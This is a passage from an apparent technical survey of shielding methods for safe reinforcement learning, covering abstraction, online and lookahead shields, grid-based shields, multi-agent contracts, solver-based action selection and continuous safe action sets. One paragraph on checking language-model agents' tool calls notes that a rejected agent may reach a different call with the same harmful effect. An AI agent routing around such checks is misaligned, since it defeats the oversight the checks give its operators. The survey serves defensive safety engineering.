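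If no dropped variable affects the ones on the list, the reduced model is exact, and the shield permits the same actions as one computed from the full model. A designer can also drop a variable that does affect safety, as long as the reduced model is conservative. Let α(s) be the reduced state that stands for the full state s. The model is conservative if it meets three conditions:

- If s is unsafe, so is α(s).
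- The same actions are available in s and α(s), a condition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also impose.
- If action a can lead from s to s′ in the full model, it can lead from α(s) to α(s′) in the reduced one.

If the shield permits an action in α(s), every possible next state belongs to a reduced state that is also safe, so the earlier induction proof still holds. States with the same α(s) may have different risks, so a shield with a risk limit must use an upper bound on those risks rather than their average.

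For example, suppose the road in the braking example is either dry or wet, and a moving car always slides one extra cell when it is wet. Dropping this variable halves the model from 88 states to 44, but the result depends on what the reduced model assumes:

| Assumption about the road | State-action pairs permitted | Safe when dry | Safe when wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dry | 102 | Yes | No |
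| The car may slide at any step | 84 | Yes | Yes |

The shield that assumes a dry road lets a car six cells from the wall accelerate from speed 2 to speed 3. On a wet road, the car moves four cells and ends up two cells from the wall. Even if it then brakes, it moves three cells and crashes. The conservative shield prevents this, but on a dry road it blocks 18 state-action pairs that would be safe.

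Users can easily make the unsafe assumption by accident. In Uppaal Coshy, the user lists the variables to keep, and the tool fixes all the others at their initial values. If the user leaves out the road's condition and the road starts dry, the tool computes a shield for a road that is always dry. Brorholt and colleagues warn that leaving out the wrong variable can make a shield unsound. As a rule of thumb, they suggest omitting only variables that have the same value whenever the agent acts and those that merely track performance, such as cost.

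### Analysing only the near future

An agent usually visits only a small fraction of the possible states, so analysing all of them in advance can be wasteful. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that works while the agent is running. It suits agents that do not have to make a decision at every step. For example, a service robot in a factory may choose a corridor and then take some time to reach the end of it. The shield uses this time to check the robot's next options:

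```
when the agent starts a task:
    arrivals ← all states in which it could reach its next decision
    model ← all states reachable from there within h more turns
    for each task u available at the next decision:
        risk[u] ← lowest probability of a violation in the model
                  if the agent chooses u

when the agent arrives:
    permit every task u with δ × risk[u] ≤ smallest risk
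```

The agent can arrive in many different states because other robots keep moving in the meantime. The calculated risk is an average over these states, weighted by their probabilities. If another robot chooses a route before the agent arrives, the shield can update the risks quickly by reusing those the program has already calculated from the states that follow.

The full model never has to be stored in memory. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with the two-player Snake game, where the snakes choose a direction at each crossing. The calculation times given earlier depended mainly on the horizon. Increasing the snakes' length from 10 to 15 made little difference, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length.

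Computing a shield in advance with a horizon of nearly 30 steps would take more than ten seconds for each of thousands of decision states. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that the whole computation would take days and produce a very large table.

The main difficulty with online shielding is that the shield must finish computing before the agent's next decision, but the method has no upper limit on computing time. If the shield has not finished, the agent needs a safe way to wait. A plane cannot stop in the air. A robot might be able to stop in a corridor, but the designer still has to check that nothing will run into it while it waits.

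Könighofer and colleagues recommend online shielding when the average time between decisions is longer than the average calculation time. They also recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time to calculate, and the number of states within the horizon can become too large.

The guarantee is no stronger than that of a δ-shield computed in advance, so it does not limit the total risk over a whole run.

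In Snake, a simple Q-learning agent using online shielding with a horizon of 15 steps never lost a training game through a collision. After training, the agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, compared with 54 for an agent trained and tested without one.

Könighofer and colleagues also trained deep Q-learning agents that earned a large reward for winning, including by cutting off the other snake. Some received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

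| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% limit, plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% limit, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

The penalties helped, but once the shield was removed, the agents trained with it still did worse than the agent trained without one. An online shield therefore has to keep meeting its deadlines after training.

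### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A designer who has a simulator but no usable model can try out actions in the simulator before the agent takes them. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for Atari games, whose rules are hidden inside an emulator. For each action, the shield searches for a sequence of H steps that starts with that action and contains no violation, and it blocks the action if no such sequence exists. If this would block every action, the agent follows its original policy.

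One safe sequence is enough because the emulator is deterministic once a game has started. In a random environment, the shield would have to check every possible outcome of each action.

The study defines 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as not losing a life, not overheating the gun in Assault and not stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. The program detects violations from the number of lives, the score and the image on the screen. Without a shield, all six trained agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties were satisfied by every agent.

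The shield worked best for properties that Giacobbe and colleagues call shallow. In the full version of the paper, a property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided a violation by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. With a bound of five steps, both agents tested satisfied all of these properties without further training. The shield made no difference to many of the others, and one agent violated 26 of the full version's 43 properties in every run, with or without it.

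A larger bound would catch more violations, but the search grows exponentially with the bound. With 18 actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. The program rarely has to try them all, because it first simulates the agent's own choices and looks for alternatives only if those choices lead to a violation.

Some dangers are too far in the future for this kind of search. In Bowling, one property requires that the player not miss all the pins, but the ball reaches the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. By the time the shield can detect a miss, it is too late to prevent it.

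The braking car needs a much shorter search. The shield has to block 18 state-action pairs, and the number it catches depends on how many steps it examines, including the action itself:

| Steps examined | Unsafe pairs blocked | Unsafe pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 |

The three pairs that a two-step check misses all put the car two cells from the wall at speed 3, where it gets through the first step of braking but crashes on the second. A car with a top speed of v needs a check of v steps, because a car that is one cell short of its stopping distance may not crash until the last step in which it moves. For a real machine, a designer can estimate how many steps to check from the longest time the machine takes to stop or recover.

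A search that finds no violation within its bound does not prove that the agent will be safe afterwards. One solution is to require every sequence to end in a state from which a known backup policy can keep the agent safe indefinitely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this with a shield that checks that the backup policy can return the system to a set of states it never has to leave.

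In the braking example, a parked car is in such a state. A car that chooses speed 3 needs four steps to stop, one at speed 3 and three to slow down, so a shield that looks only three steps ahead never allows that choice. A horizon that is too short therefore makes this shield too strict, whereas it makes an ordinary lookahead shield unsafe. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2026 method gives each step a small risk allowance, and the allowances add up to the limit for the whole run. Running the check at every step can take most of the training time.

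*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate dangers beyond the steps simulated by a learned simulator. This extends the lookahead without a longer simulation, but both the critic and the simulator can be wrong, so the method does not guarantee safety.

### Grouping continuous states into cells

A system with continuous variables, such as position and velocity, has infinitely many states. To use the backward algorithm, a designer can divide the states into a finite number of cells:

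1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. Mark a cell as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe.
3. For each cell and action, find all the cells that the system could reach from any point in the starting cell.
4. Run the backward algorithm on the cells.

The resulting shield permits an action only if it is safe from every point in the cell. This gives an absolute guarantee of safety, provided step 3 finds every reachable cell.

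Small cells make the analysis require more computation, while large cells can make the shield block safe actions. Brorholt and colleagues' 2024 paper illustrates the problem with large cells using an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and never hits it. On a grid of squares one unit wide, the algorithm marks every cell as unsafe. The squares do not follow the circular path, so each contains some point that leads to a cell already marked as unsafe.

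#### Choosing better coordinates

Smaller squares could solve this problem, but so can a change of coordinates. If the grid uses the object's angle and its distance from the centre, each cell covers part of a ring. The distance never changes, so an object outside the obstacle stays outside it, and the algorithm does not mark any more cells as unsafe.

The program finds where an action leads by converting points in a cell back to the original coordinates, simulating the action and converting the results to the new coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way is also safe in the original system if the program finds all reachable cells.

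The same idea helps with the braking car. Its spare distance, z = d − v(v − 1)/2, is the number of cells that would be left if it braked to a stop. Braking does not change z, and the car is in a dangerous state exactly when z is negative. The earlier grid grouped distances into blocks of up to four cells and permitted 63 state-action pairs. Grouping values of z into blocks of four, with one block starting at 0, permits 88 of the 102 safe pairs and uses 13 cells instead of 12.

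Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on three systems:

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | Angle and offset from a fitted curve | 900 | 400 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |

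Energy is a good coordinate for the ball because it stays constant while the ball is in free fall. If the second coordinate is height, the two don't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one, so the algorithm marks every cell as unsafe.

For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They ran the backward algorithm for only three steps on a coarse grid, which showed the approximate shape of the boundary between safe and dangerous states. They then fitted a curve to this boundary and measured the angular velocity relative to that curve. A grid of 400 cells had no safe cells in the original coordinates, but was fine enough to produce a shield in the new ones.

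#### Sampling and compact shields

Finding every cell that an action can reach is often the hardest step. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) introduced a faster method that simulates a sample of points from each cell. This method is not guaranteed to find every reachable cell, but for the bouncing ball it took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that is.

Uppaal Coshy automates the sampling method, then merges neighbouring cells as described earlier and stores the result as a decision tree. Brorholt and colleagues report these results:

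| System | Cells | Time to compute shield | Regions after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 seconds | 2,972 | 53 seconds |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 seconds | 571 | 21 seconds |
| Random walk with a deadline | 40,000 | 82 seconds | 60 | 1.5 seconds |
| Simple water tank | 168 | 0.1 seconds | 24 | 0.1 seconds |

Merging saves memory, but the tool must compute the full grid first. Changing the coordinates also saves computation, because the grid itself needs fewer cells. When Brorholt and colleagues used energy as a coordinate in Uppaal Coshy, the grid for the ball had only 1,300 cells. The tool computed the shield in 5 seconds, and merging reduced it to 79 regions.

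Because the tool relies on sampling, its users should test the finished shield. The ball's shield had no violations in 10,000 test runs of 120 seconds each. At 99% confidence, the probability of a violation in one such run is therefore at most about 0.05%.

The user also has to decide what happens if the system leaves the grid, for example because the ball moves faster than the highest velocity the grid covers. By default, Uppaal Coshy reports an error. The user can instead treat leaving the grid as safe, which permits more actions but is justified only if nothing dangerous can happen outside it.

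### An application to hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a grid-based shield to a simulated aircraft flying at several times the speed of sound. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, and the grid divides the state space into about 10,000 cells. The agent has 20 actions, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings.

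The shield limits air pressure, heating and aerodynamic load, and keeps speed between Mach 4 and Mach 15. Before training, the backward algorithm removes the cells that have no safe action. The agent then uses Q-learning and applies the mask to both its choices and its learning targets. To avoid abrupt changes in the controls, it first looks for permitted actions close to its previous one.

The aircraft also has a preferred range around level flight at an altitude of 35,000 metres and a speed of 2,500 metres per second. It may leave this range, but its reward encourages it to return. In Rastgoftar's simulation, the aircraft starts with a flight-path angle outside the range, moves into it and stays there without breaking any of the hard limits.

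This is a realistic use of a small set of actions, but the guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. The algorithm tests each action from only one representative point per cell, so an action that passes may be unsafe elsewhere in the cell. In the braking car example, if a cell covers distances from 4 to 7 and the algorithm tests only 6, it will classify accelerating from speed 2 as safe, even though the car would crash from a distance of 4 or 5.

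Testing more points would make such mistakes less likely. Testing three values for each of the four variables would require 81 points per cell and about 16 million single-step simulations, compared with 200,000 for one point per cell. For an absolute guarantee, the designer would also need a bound on how much the outcome can vary between the tested points, and would have to treat every cell within that margin as reachable.

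## Choosing safely among too many discrete actions to list

Smaller models help when there are too many states, but they help little when a controller must choose among too many actions, such as the 3.5 billion joint actions of 20 cars. A designer can avoid checking every action by testing only those the policy proposes, splitting each action into parts, or using an optimisation solver to construct an action that satisfies the constraints.

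### Checking only what the policy proposes

A post-shield can check one proposal after another until it finds a safe one:

```
repeat up to k times:
    a ← action sampled from the policy
    if every possible next state after a is safe:
        take a and stop
take the fallback action
```

The number of checks no longer depends on the number of actions. But the shield still has to determine whether a state is safe, and the set W for 20 cars is far too large to store.

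One solution is model-predictive shielding, described in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, which uses a backup policy, as recovery-based shielding does. The shield simulates the proposed action and accepts it only if it leads to a state from which the backup policy is safe. Otherwise the backup policy acts. If the backup policy is safe from the agent's starting state, it is always available, because the shield accepts only actions after which it will still be safe. For the braking car, the backup policy is to brake until the car stops, so the test takes only a few simulated steps. The method assumes a deterministic environment.

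The agent needs the fallback when all k of the policy's proposals fail the safety check. If the proposals are independent and each is safe with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of proposals that are safe | All of 1 fail | All of 5 fail | All of 20 fail | Proposals needed to keep failures below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.03% | Almost never | 5 |
| 8% | 92% | 66% | 19% | 83 |
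| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 688 |

The share of safe actions tends to fall as actions gain more parts. In the braking example, a random action in a safe state is safe 85% of the time on average. If 20 cars each propose a safe action with that probability and cannot affect each other, the joint action is safe only 4% of the time. If five joint actions were proposed, all five would be unsafe 82% of the time.

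The formula is too optimistic for many trained policies. A policy that gives nearly all its probability to one action will propose that action repeatedly, and a deterministic policy will always propose the same one. Excluding rejected actions from later proposals solves this problem.

A ranked list, like the lists of three that Alshiekh and colleagues used, also avoids repeats and follows the agent's preferences. But the highest-ranked actions are often similar. The five best plans for 20 cars might differ only in what the last car does, and all five might include the same unsafe move by the first car. The list can also be hard to produce, because an ordinary deep Q-network has one output for each action and cannot have billions of outputs.

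Repeated sampling would match a full mask if the shield could keep sampling until it found a safe action. It would then choose each safe action a with probability π(a | s)/p, where p is the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. With a limit of k proposals, the agent takes the fallback if all k are unsafe, even if good safe actions exist, and the shield cannot determine whether safe actions are rare or absent. The learning algorithm also lacks p, which it needs to calculate the masked probabilities, and the highest value among all permitted actions, which it needs for a masked Q-learning target.

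Agents built on language models need this kind of check because their actions are pieces of text or calls to software tools, which no program can list in advance. Before executing a proposed call, a program can check the tool's name and arguments against a set of rules. One rule might allow the agent to delete files only in a temporary folder. Another might forbid it to send emails after it has read a confidential document, which is a condition on past events like those in pure-past action masking. If the program rejects a call and explains why, the next proposal is no longer independent of the last. The explanation may help the agent find a safe alternative or lead it to a different call with the same harmful effect. The fallback can be to do nothing or to ask the user. Such rules cover only what the program can determine from the call, which does not always include what a command will do.

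### Splitting an action into parts

If the 20 cars cannot affect each other, the shield can check each car's move separately and request new proposals only for the cars whose moves are unsafe. With up to five proposals per car, the probability that at least one car needs its fallback is about 0.15%, compared with 82% with up to five joint proposals for all 20 cars.

Checking each car separately also makes full masks practical again. Each car has three actions, so the masks for 20 cars have 60 entries in total. The analysis before training shrinks too. For five cars, it covered 660 state-action pairs instead of 40 billion. The result is exact if each car's action affects only that car's state and the safety rule sets a separate condition for each car.

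When the parts of an action interact, masking each part separately can be unsafe or too strict. Suppose two drones are on opposite sides of a narrow gap. Each can wait or enter, and they collide only if both enter. Three of the four joint actions are safe, but separate masks for the two drones cannot forbid only the fourth.

| How each drone's mask is computed | Drone 1 may | Drone 2 may | Result |
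|---|---|---|---|
| Permit a move if it is safe with at least one move by the other drone | Wait or enter | Wait or enter | The drones can collide |
| Permit a move only if it is safe with every move by the other drone | Wait | Wait | Safe, but neither drone ever gets through |
| Drone 2 promises to wait | Wait or enter | Wait | Safe, and drone 1 can get through |

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* uses an example with the same structure to show how the first approach fails. If a designer reduces the set of safe joint states to what each agent can observe, every observation may look safe even though one combination of them is not. Treating an observation as safe only if every joint state consistent with it is safe makes the masks sound, but can leave agents with few or no useful actions.

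If one program controls both drones, it can choose their moves in sequence and compute the second drone's mask after the first drone's choice. This keeps all three safe combinations. With 20 cars, the program checks 60 options instead of 3.5 billion, but each check is harder because the shield has to compute whether the remaining cars can still complete a safe joint action.

Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* that choosing the parts of an action in sequence is slow and imposes an order that may be artificial. Their policy is a diffusion model, which starts with every part of the action blank and fills the parts in over several rounds. They used it for sequences of moves in Atari games and for teams in simulated football, among other tasks. A policy like this could propose actions for a post-shield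 to check.

Another option is to divide the state space into regions, each with its own shield, so that an agent switches shields as it moves between regions. This saves a lot of computation only if few agents interact at a time.

### Letting one agent rely on another

The promise in the last row of the table is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for proving a system correct by proving something about each of its parts. Each part guarantees a certain behaviour, which the proofs for other parts may assume.

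*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* applies this to a line of cars. The front car changes speed at random. Every second, each of the other cars brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. It must keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres. If two cars collide, both stop.

The obvious approach is to give each car a shield that only has to maintain the gap ahead. But no such shield exists for a car in the middle of the line. The car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill, after which it could no longer control the gap ahead. The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The designer computes the shields in three steps:

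1. Put the agents in order, here from back to front, and choose a guarantee for each.
2. Compute the first agent's shield without assuming anything about the others.
3. For each later agent, remove from the model all behaviour that would break an earlier agent's guarantee, then compute the agent's shield.

An agent may rely only on agents earlier in the order. This rules out a circular argument in which two cars each rely on the other to prevent a crash. The cars do not need to communicate while driving, because their shields already specify what each car is responsible for.

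Separate shields took far less time to compute than a single shield for all the cars. With a maximum gap of 200 metres, a single shield for three cars, two of them controlled, was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use a copy of it.

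The agents then learned one at a time, so that each trained alongside agents whose policies were already fixed. The score to minimise was the sum of the gaps. The trained shielded cars scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best policy from MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, scored lower without a shield, at 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. In other runs, MAPPO's score often exceeded 100,000, mainly because of penalties for safety violations.

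The second test was a chemical plant with ten production units, each opening or closing three inflows to its storage tank. The paper counts nine actions per unit, or 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) joint actions, but three inflows that are each open or closed would give eight actions per unit and about 1.1 billion joint actions. Computing a single shield was infeasible, while computing the separate shields took less than a second. The shielded agents that learned one at a time reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO policy.

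Choosing the guarantees can take some thought, and they can be stricter than the original rule. In the plant, the original rule says that no tank may overflow and that units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot keep itself from running empty on its own, because its outside supplier may not meet the demand. The designers therefore required every unit to avoid running empty. This made the separate shields possible but forbade some joint behaviour that the original rule allowed.

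### Certifying all the promises together

Some agents cannot be put in order because each has to rely on the others. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by giving every agent a promise, written in temporal logic, and checking all the promises at once. They call the set of promises a contract. A contract is certified if it meets two conditions:

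1. If every agent keeps its promise, the system obeys the overall safety rule.
2. From the starting state, the agents can have separate masks that always leave each of them at least one action and never allow a combination that breaks a promise.

The algorithm for the second condition is a variant of the backward algorithm. It starts with all states in which every promise still holds. It then removes any state where it cannot give each agent a non-empty set of actions such that every combination of those actions leads only to remaining states. It repeats this until nothing changes. The sets it finds for the remaining states become the agents' masks. Each agent relies on all the others, but the argument is not circular, because the algorithm checked the masks in combination and the earlier induction proof applies to them.

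In one test environment, Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. Without promises from the other two, the runner's mask has to account for the possibility that they step off their plates, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. If they promise to stay in place until the runner reaches the goal, the mask can let it through.

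Before training, a program generates candidate contracts and keeps those it can certify. During training, a selection algorithm tries these contracts and favours those that have recently led to high team rewards. It changes contracts only between episodes, so each episode has a valid guarantee throughout.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments:

| Environment | Controlled agents | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Can separate masks enforce the rule without promises? |
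|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Foraging for food | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connecting points on a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Warehouse robots | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In the first three environments, agents with contracts earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary separate shields, and their rewards approached those of a shielded central controller. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to certify the contracts.

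All six tests involved only two or three controlled agents. Certifying a contract still requires analyzing joint states and combinations of actions, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. The method therefore improves coordination between a few agents but does not solve the problem of having very many. Where the agents can be put in order, the earlier method is the better choice for large groups, as the line of ten cars shows. Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from what it observes.

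### Using a solver to construct the action

Suppose a health service can visit 20 of its 100 patients each day. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them, and many may be impossible because of travel times or staff schedules. A randomly chosen group would rarely be good, even if it satisfied these constraints.

A mixed-integer program describes the possible actions with linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers, instead of listing them. For the two drones, let x₁ be 1 if the first drone enters the gap and 0 if it waits, and define x₂ the same way for the second drone. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 forbids the collision and allows the other three joint actions. A solver then searches for the best action that satisfies every constraint, and it can rule out large groups of actions without testing each one.

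#### A value network inside the solver

*Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions for Coupled Restless Bandits* (Xu, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in an algorithm called SEQUOIA. Its Q-network takes the state and a candidate action as input and estimates the action's long-term value. The solver looks for the permitted action with the highest estimate.

To make this possible, SEQUOIA translates the network into constraints. Each hidden unit calculates x = max(0, w · y + b), where y is the unit's input and w and b are learned numbers. The mixed-integer program represents this as

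w · y + b = x − t, with x ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0,

and adds a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If z is 1, x must be 0, and if z is 0, t must be 0. Together, these constraints give x exactly the value that the network would calculate. A network with D hidden layers of P units needs about D × P of these yes-or-no variables.

Xu and colleagues tested SEQUOIA on four tasks with 20, 40 or 100 patients, whose condition changes even if no one visits them. The agent had to choose health campaigns, match workers to patients' free times, assign patients without overloading workers, or plan routes on a map of the London Underground. SEQUOIA's rewards were on average 24.8% higher than existing methods' rewards. One existing method sampled 100 actions and chose the one with the highest expected immediate reward. With 20 patients, that method did almost as well as a solver with the same short-term goal, but with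 100 patients it did much worse than the solver.

Training is slow mainly because it requires solving so many problems. Q-learning needs the best next action for every record in every batch, so 1,000 episodes of 20 steps with batches of 32 would require solving 640,000 problems. Xu and colleagues reduced this work by first training the network on immediate rewards and storing solutions for reuse. Training still took 25.5 minutes with 20 patients, 76.7 minutes with 40 and 475.2 minutes with 100, using a network with only two layers of 32 units.

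Some of the shortcuts would be unsuitable for training on a real system. SEQUOIA simulates some forbidden actions to give the network more varied experience. In the routing task, it also ignores the route constraints during training, which reduces the largest problem from 14,740 variables to 100. The final agent obeys the constraints, but its value estimates may be based on later visits that no permitted route could combine. Ordinary Q-learning has the same problem when its target is unmasked.

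#### A policy that gives the solver its objective

The solver's problem is easier if it doesn't include the network. In structured reinforcement learning (SRL), introduced in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (Hoppe, Baty and colleagues, 2025), the policy network scores each part of an action. The solver then finds the permitted action with the highest total score. For route planning, the solver can be an ordinary shortest-path algorithm.

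Training such a policy is difficult because a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen action the same, so the gradient is zero. SRL adds random noise to the scores several times and solves the problem for each noisy version. A second network estimates the value of each resulting action, and the algorithm moves the scores towards a weighted average of these actions that gives more weight to those with higher estimated values.

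SRL outperformed PPO by 16% in scheduling vehicles, 77% in choosing which products to offer and 92% in reaching a moving target on a grid. Both methods used the same kind of solver to choose only permitted actions, so the improvement came from how SRL learns rather than from the constraints. SRL needed up to 61 solver calls per update and 31 to 34 minutes of training, while PPO needed two calls per update and 3 to 10 minutes.

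Kong, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, also use a network to set the solver's objective, but their policy, LSFlow, is random. It produces a cost for each part of the action, and the solver finds the permitted action with the lowest total cost. Doubling every cost does not change the answer, so only the direction of the cost vector matters, and the possible directions form a sphere. To choose the costs, LSFlow starts from a random point on this sphere and uses the learned network to move it step by step. Kong and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution over the sphere can produce any random policy over the permitted actions.

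LSFlow also needs fewer solver calls. Its value network evaluates the cost vector directly, so training requires only one call per environment step. In the scheduling task, a policy update took less than a second, compared with about six minutes when the value network evaluated actions instead. The value changes abruptly wherever a slightly different cost vector leads to a different action, so the algorithm averages over nearby vectors to make learning more stable.

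Kong and colleagues compared the methods on SEQUOIA's four tasks:

| Method | Scheduling reward | Routing reward | Assignment reward | Campaign reward | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 sampled actions | 16.89 | 18.29 | 22.25 | 15.16 | 0.52 hours |
| SEQUOIA | 24.00 | 20.99 | 32.99 | 10.84 | 9.11 hours |
| SRL | 24.50 | 25.32 | 28.46 | 13.36 | 3.89 hours |
| LSFlow | 28.85 | 28.51 | 35.93 | 17.21 | 1.29 hours |

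Here the sampling method used a learned estimate of long-term value. It trained fastest and chose better health campaigns than SEQUOIA and SRL, so it is worth trying before a more complicated method.

Even after training, all three solver-based methods must solve an optimisation problem for every decision. Kong and colleagues describe the extra time this takes as an open challenge. A designer can set a time limit, because an action can satisfy the constraints without being the best one. If the solver has found any permitted action by the deadline, the agent can take it. Otherwise, the agent needs a fallback.

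Another option is a faster approximate method. In the assignment task, Xu and colleagues let the yes-or-no variables take values between 0 and 1, then used those values as probabilities to sample a definite action. In the same amount of time, this found much better actions than their usual solver. But an action sampled this way can break a constraint, so a shield should check it.

### Making the solver account for future states

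The constraints in these experiments, such as a limit on the number of visits or the length of a route, apply to the current action. They do not ensure that the agent will still have a safe action at the next step. A high value estimate does not ensure this either, because the network may have underestimated the risk.

For the braking car, the constraint v′ ≤ d rules out only a crash in the current step, so it has the same weakness as the one-step check. The constraint should instead be v′(v′ + 1)/2 ≤ d, which keeps the car in W. With 20 cars that cannot affect each other, the designer needs only one such constraint per car.

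For interacting cars, W may have no simple formula. The designer can then have the solver plan several steps ahead and require the plan to end in a state from which a backup policy is safe, such as one where every car is parked. Planning four steps ahead requires about four times as many variables as planning one. If the environment is unpredictable, the plan must also work for every outcome the model allows, which can add many more constraints.

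The designer can also combine the solver with a post-shield. If the shield rejects an action a*, the program adds a constraint that excludes it and runs the solver again. When all the variables are 0 or 1, this constraint is

Σ (1 − xᵢ) over all i with a*ᵢ = 1, plus Σ xᵢ over all i with a*ᵢ = 0, must be at least 1.

The constraint forces at least one part of the action to change, but it excludes only one action at a time. If the shield can identify which parts conflict, the program can exclude many more. Suppose there would be a collision if car 3 accelerated while car 4 braked, whatever the other 18 cars did. A single constraint against that pair of moves would rule out 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, joint actions.

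## Keeping continuous actions safe

A shield cannot test every steering angle or motor force, because there are infinitely many. It has to describe the safe actions as a set, for example by giving the ends of an interval or the edges of a polygon. It can then replace an unsafe action with any member of the set, project it onto the nearest member, or use a mask that confines the agent's choices to the set.

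### From a list of actions to a set

Suppose the car approaching the wall can have any distance d, any speed v from 0 to 3 and any acceleration a from −1 to 1. As before, each step changes the speed to v + a, and the car then moves that far. If it brakes as hard as it can from then on, it covers a total of

(v + a) + (v + a − 1) + (v + a − 2) + …,

counting only the positive terms. The action is safe if this total is at most d. At d = 3.6 and v = 2, an acceleration of 0.2 gives 2.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.6, so the car would stop exactly at the wall. The safe action set is therefore the interval from −1 to 0.2.

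The designer could return to a list by allowing only accelerations of −1, 0 and 1. The shield would then permit only −1 and 0, so the car could never use the small acceleration that is still safe. A list can also miss every safe action. If the levels are 0.5 apart and only actions between 0.1 and 0.4 are safe, the list contains no safe action. Finer levels help, but the number of combinations then grows exponentially, as with the six-joint robot arm. Krasowski and colleagues describe a driving study by Wang (2022) in which agents using masking with three discrete actions reached the goal less often than agents using projection with continuous ones, possibly because three actions were too few.

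When an action has several parts, the safe range of one part often depends on the others, so the safe set is not a box. In a quadrotor with two controllable thrusts, for example, the sum of the thrusts lifts the machine and their difference tilts it. Designers usually describe such a set with a convex shape, which contains the whole straight line segment between any two of its points. One common choice is a zonotope, the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding a multiple, from −1 to 1, of each of several fixed vectors called generators. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram, and more generators give polygons with more sides.

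A convex set can be too restrictive. A car heading for an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or the right but not drive straight on, so its safe steering angles form two separate intervals, and a convex set of safe angles can include angles from only one of them.

### Finding the safe action set

Control engineers call a set like W a control invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some available action will keep the system in it. As before, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is in W. One way to compute W is to use a grid over the states, but other ways of describing W avoid storing every cell.

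In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues described W by a list of linear inequalities, Cs ≤ q, and the possible next states by a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G. The action is safe if

Cc + |CG|𝟏 ≤ q,

where 𝟏 is a column of ones. For each inequality, this takes the value at the centre and adds the most that each generator could contribute. Suppose a drone must stay below 10 metres and an action would take it to about 9.2 metres. If wind could add 0.5 metres and model error 0.2, the worst case is 9.9 metres and the action passes.

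This formula tests one action at a time. To find a whole set of safe actions, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, solve an optimisation problem that looks for the largest zonotope of actions such that:

- the machine can perform every action in the zonotope
- every possible next state is in W
- the system breaks no constraint between one step and the next

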